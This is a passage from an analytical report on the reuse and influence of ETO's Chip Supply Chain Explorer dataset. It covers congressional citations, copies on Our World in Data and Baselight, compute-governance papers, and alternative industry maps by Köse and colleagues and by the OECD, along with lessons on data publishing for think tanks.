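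Three months later the committee published its report on sales of chipmaking tools to China, and its notes don't mention the Explorer or the July analysis. The report relies mainly on sales records that the committee obtained from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. It gives China's share of the tool market as 3.2% worldwide and 14% within China in 2023, citing CSIS and another think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, and CSET had already published shares for 2024.

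The committee did cite older CSET work, a translation of the 2015 roadmap and a March 2021 report by Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson. It cited the report twice, to support the claims that Chinese toolmakers may be unable to absorb more state money and that they need many customers and constant feedback. The committee bases its argument for broader controls on the second claim.

At least one adviser to the committee therefore knew about the new data. The committee still published older shares, most likely because it was asking which Chinese companies had bought foreign tools, and the Explorer doesn't record buyers. Khan may have drawn on the July findings in private, but there is no public evidence that they changed a recommendation. The 2021 report is more likely to have influenced the committee, which used it to support a specific proposal, but the committee may have settled on broader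 controls before looking for research to support them.

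## Reuse of the data and lessons for other think tanks

ETO released the Explorer's 2022 dataset under the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone republish and adapt the data without asking, even commercially, if they credit the source. The best-documented reuse is by Our World in Data, a website that charts statistics on global problems.

### Our World in Data's copy

On July 7, 2023, Our World in Data downloaded the file provision.csv from CSET's public GitHub repository. The metadata for Our World in Data's *Fabrication* (2023) include the download link, the licence and a full credit to ETO. The file covers the whole supply chain, but Our World in Data charted only countries' shares of the three main stages. The chart is listed with others on AI research, investment and training, so people may find it without looking for chip data.

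Our World in Data probably dated the shares to 2021 instead of 2019 because the description it reproduced gives no year for them and says the dataset reflects how researchers understood the supply chain "in early 2021".

ETO replaced most of the old shares in July 2025. Our World in Data updated its record on May 12, 2026, but the record still cited the 2022 release. The site still listed the chart that June.

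By then, another data site, Baselight, had also copied Our World in Data's copy. Baselight hosts it as Our World in Data's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain Assessing National Competitiveness*, where the description still lists the early-2021 data as the "current version". The page also has a "Verified Source" badge, which presumably confirms that the data came from Our World in Data but doesn't show whether they are out of date.

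The licence doesn't require people to update their copies, so nobody broke it. ETO can correct its own site but not other sites that use the data, and it may not know they exist. A publisher can reduce the problem by putting the year next to each share in the file, since people copy the file, and by telling known users about each new release.

The download link leads to the main branch of the repository, which holds whatever version is current. Someone who follows the link to check the chart may get a different file from the one Our World in Data used. A link to a fixed version would avoid this.

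### A template for other technologies

In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2023), John VerWey, one of the Explorer's creators, offers policymakers a template for mapping the supply chains of emerging technologies using the Explorer and ETO's Map of Science. Governments want to promote these technologies at home and keep them from competitors. VerWey argues that neither effort can succeed without attention to the products a technology depends on.

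CSET's *Summary of Through a Glass, Darkly* sets out three steps, each of which needs more detailed information than the last:

1. Get a basic understanding of the field, including what exists, how people use it and what remains unknown.
2. Analyse the parts of the field that matter for the question.
3. Build a map of the findings.

Most of the work is collecting the names of laboratories and firms, working out how they are related and measuring their progress. VerWey found no single source with detailed worldwide data, so he recommends combining several, such as patents, publications and public research funding.

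The Map of Science helps with the first step. It groups research papers into clusters that users can filter by subject. ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* narrows the map to 28 clusters and sorts them by the percentage of their articles that concern chip design and fabrication. Many cover what could follow today's chip technologies as these reach their limits. A few minutes' browsing can produce a useful result like this, but ETO's *Documentation* says the map leaves out papers available only in China-based journals. That is a serious gap for a template meant partly to help governments keep up with competitors.

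VerWey's later CSET study, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, found that publications on EUV lithography rose sharply around the time that public-private partnerships began, but decades of work remained. Restricting the technology at that point would have been premature and might have slowed the research. The study concludes that data on publications and investment can show signs of an emerging technology, and which laboratories and companies are strong in it, but that recognising such a technology in near-real time is hard.

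Even this may be too favourable to the method, because EUV lithography succeeded. A harder test would include technologies that had a similar burst of publications and then failed. Without them, no one can say how often the signs would mislead a government.

The last step is also harder to transfer than CSET's description of the Explorer's method as "technology agnostic" suggests. The arrangement into stages, processes, inputs and suppliers could suit batteries or vaccines just as well. The Map of Science already covers many fields, but someone would have to collect the inputs and suppliers for each new supply chain. ETO's *Our datasets* lists seven public datasets, and only the one on chips is about a supply chain.

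### Little direct use in compute governance

There is little evidence that people working on compute governance use the Explorer directly. Its data still looks like a natural fit for their work, because the case for compute governance rests partly on how few firms can make AI chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through computing power. Large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, computing power is measurable, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. The last point also supports the paper's idea of an international chip registry. If only a few companies make AI chips, a regulator can ask each of them to report its sales.

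Sastry and colleagues credit nine sources for their chart of this concentration, including the British regulator Ofcom, but not the Explorer. They refer readers to a 2023 work by Thadani and Allen for an overview of chip supply chains by country. They do cite Khan and Mann, who co-wrote CSET's 2021 report, but they cite a 2020 work, for the claim that AI chips make AI systems faster and more efficient.

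*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints and industrial policy, measures market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market, scores 8,100. The fast memory used with AI chips scores 4,174, and design software 2,030.

The sources for these figures include "CSET and Khan et al." and three market research firms. The paper credits the firms with the data on cloud computing, design software, packaging and memory, so CSET's work is probably the source for another step, such as EUV scanners. "Khan et al." is presumably the 2021 report, but "CSET" could mean the Explorer or something else, so the figures may not come directly from the Explorer.

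One explanation is that the field often needs different data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how much of certain supplies each AI chip uses up. It needed quantities and costs per chip, which it took from sources such as company disclosures and analysts' reports. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023), a guide for people forecasting China's progress, compares manufacturers using transistor densities from Wikipedia and WikiChip. The Explorer's market shares can't substitute for either kind of data.

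Timing may also have mattered, because the claim by Sastry and colleagues is about the number of firms, and the Explorer had market shares only for countries when they published it in February 2024. Researchers can now get company shares from the Explorer, but it has the most detail on firms that supply fabs, whereas a chip registry would deal mainly with the fabs themselves, packaging firms and cloud providers.

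Citations probably understate how much people learn from a tool made to orient beginners. Someone could use the Explorer to find out what a resist track is, then cite the maker's annual report. Still, there is very little evidence that the project has changed compute governance.

### What others can copy

Another think tank could easily adopt several of ETO's practices. The most useful is publishing the raw files next to the interface, since Our World in Data needed only a file to reuse the data. ETO's *Direct access to our data* describes a portal where each dataset comes with access instructions, a full list of fields, suggested uses, methods and limitations. ETO also holds office hours for users and lets them book live support.

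Other think tanks can copy the list of unsuitable uses just as easily. A clear warning that the data don't show where production happens can prevent a bad analysis better than a long account of methods.

According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Explorer, icons in the tool let users report a problem with a specific data point. This suits a dataset with hundreds of companies, because an outsider may know more about one of them than the staff do. Someone who knew that Mattson had a Chinese owner, for example, could have reported the error without reviewing the rest of the data.

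Saved links are useful for sharing a view with a colleague but poor as evidence in a publication, because they preserve only the filter and the data behind it can change. A reader who follows a link from a 2024 report will see newer shares and may conclude that the report got them wrong. ETO's recommended citation doesn't solve this, because it includes the tool's name and link but no release date.

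The change log could help, but in July 2025 it had only two entries, and the second covers that month's whole update in one line. A numbered release, with a permanent copy of the files and a list of reassigned companies, would let readers check old citations. This would take little extra work, since staff have to make those changes anyway.

Keeping the data current takes more work. The documentation credits 17 people, plus Saif Khan in a separate acknowledgment. Four worked on design and engineering and twelve on review and testing, though probably few of them worked full-time. Even with philanthropic grants, ETO took almost three years to replace most of its 2019 shares.

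A think tank planning something similar should therefore secure funding for updates before it launches. The funding may need to cover a subscription to a commercial database, which CSET used to replace most of the old market shares. ETO intends to update the data periodically but has no major upgrades planned for the interface. That seems sensible, since the interface can stay useful for years without them.

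### What an outsider can rebuild

The commercial source made the Explorer more current but harder to check. An outsider can still do a good deal with the published shares:

- Add up the company shares to check a country's total.
- Move a company such as Mattson to another country, then see whether an input's shade changes.
- Measure concentration by firm instead of by country.

The index of squared shares can distinguish between markets that the Explorer's filter treats alike. The filter gives the same result whether one American firm has 90% of a market or two have 45% each. The index is 8,100 for the single firm and 4,050 for the two rivals, before adding the small firms that make up the rest.

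Outsiders can't check the shares against the toolmakers' revenue, because the open licence on the shares doesn't give access to the figures behind them. They also can't see which revenues TechInsights estimated, or test how moving a machine from one category to another would change the shares. An error in the commercial database would carry over into the Explorer, and users of the free files might never notice.

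TechInsights' *Semiconductor Chip Market Research Services* lists annual and quarterly forecasts and demand for equipment by region and type of chip. Subscribers could therefore study some questions about buyers that Explorer users can't, such as whether demand in China rose before new controls.

The Explorer shows only one year at a time, which is another obstacle to reuse. GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a file, so a user with some technical skill may be able to recover the older shares, but the July 2025 revisions make them hard to compare with the 2024 shares. CSET avoided much of this problem in its China analysis by calculating both years' shares from TechInsights' revenue figures. Other researchers would need access to those figures to repeat the calculation. If TechInsights agreed, CSET could publish a table of past shares using today's categories.

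### Two other ways to map the industry

Other researchers have mapped the industry without relying on market shares. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (Köse, Diem and colleagues, 2026) uses companies' own websites to identify which firms do business with each other. The OECD's *The chip landscape* uses commercial data on individual fabs to show where chips are made.

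| | Explorer | Köse and colleagues | *The chip landscape* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Market shares for inputs | Supply, partnership and ownership links between firms | Capacity to process wafers |
| Period | One year at a time | 2015–2025 | September 2025, including planned fabs |
| What the public gets | Shares by country and company | Code and derived data on request | Totals by economy |

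Köse and colleagues found 21,245 semiconductor firms in ORBIS, a commercial company database, of which 8,538 had web pages. They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages on which one of these firms linked to another. This cut 170 million pages to about 200,000. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge from each page whether one firm supplied, owned or worked with the other, and instructed it to report no relationship if the text was unclear. The resulting network has more than 1,300 firms, and running the model cost only about $130.

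To test the model, people labelled 100 of the pages by hand. The model found 70% of the relationships they had labelled, and 88% of the relationships it reported were correct. These scores may not hold for the full set, because the researchers had balanced the sample to keep pages without relationships from dominating it.

Köse and colleagues also compared their supply links with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among firms covered by both, they found 1,692 links and S&P had 3,031, but only 380 links appeared in both datasets. That is 2.3 times as many as chance would produce, which is good evidence that the method detects real relationships. They emphasise that S&P's data lacked 78% of their links, but they also missed about 87% of S&P's.

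A better language model would help only to a limited extent, because companies don't publish most of their relationships. Other research using tax records suggests that a typical firm has 30 to 50 links, while the reconstructed network had 3,340 links among nearly 820 firms in 2024. The archive also has gaps. It was missing TSMC, so the researchers had to collect that company's press releases and news pages separately.

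The method's strength is its coverage of many years. It shows Nvidia becoming more central to the industry from 2022, and the number of new links between American and Chinese firms falling sharply in 2024 and 2025. But the network doesn't record the size of each link, so a small order for spare parts counts as much as a contract for every scanner in a fab. Analysts can use the network to choose which firms to investigate, but they need other evidence to show that a firm is a chokepoint.

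Köse and colleagues' work isn't a fully independent check on the Explorer either, because they used two lists of semiconductor companies, one of them ETO's, to decide which industry codes to search in ORBIS. This is clearer evidence of reuse than anything in compute governance, and it didn't depend on the Explorer's market shares. A list of companies in a field can be useful to other researchers even when the figures attached to it are old.

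The OECD combined SEMI's fab data with two TechInsights databases, then checked and supplemented them with company reports, interviews and news coverage. The sources often differed. For example, Samsung's website listed eleven generations of logic chip technology, SEMI listed five and TechInsights eight, and only two generations appeared in all three lists. SEMI also gives just one generation per fab, often the most advanced, so its data tend to overstate advanced capacity.

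These conflicts show the risk of relying on a single provider, as the Explorer largely has since 2025. Toolmakers' revenue may be easier to measure than a fab's capabilities, so the Explorer's errors could be smaller. CSET could test this by comparing its figures for a few important markets with another provider's and publishing the differences.

The OECD's approach answers questions about location that the Explorer can't. For example, the OECD found that China was the only economy where the five largest firms had less than half of the wafer capacity. But it cautions that China's true capacity is probably higher than estimated, because some Chinese firms have little reason to disclose it.

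Outsiders can check even less of the OECD's work than of the Explorer, because the OECD publishes only totals for whole economies. Its commercial and industry sources would not otherwise cooperate. CSET published shares for individual companies from a commercial database, so other think tanks have reason to ask for more than national totals when they negotiate with a data provider.
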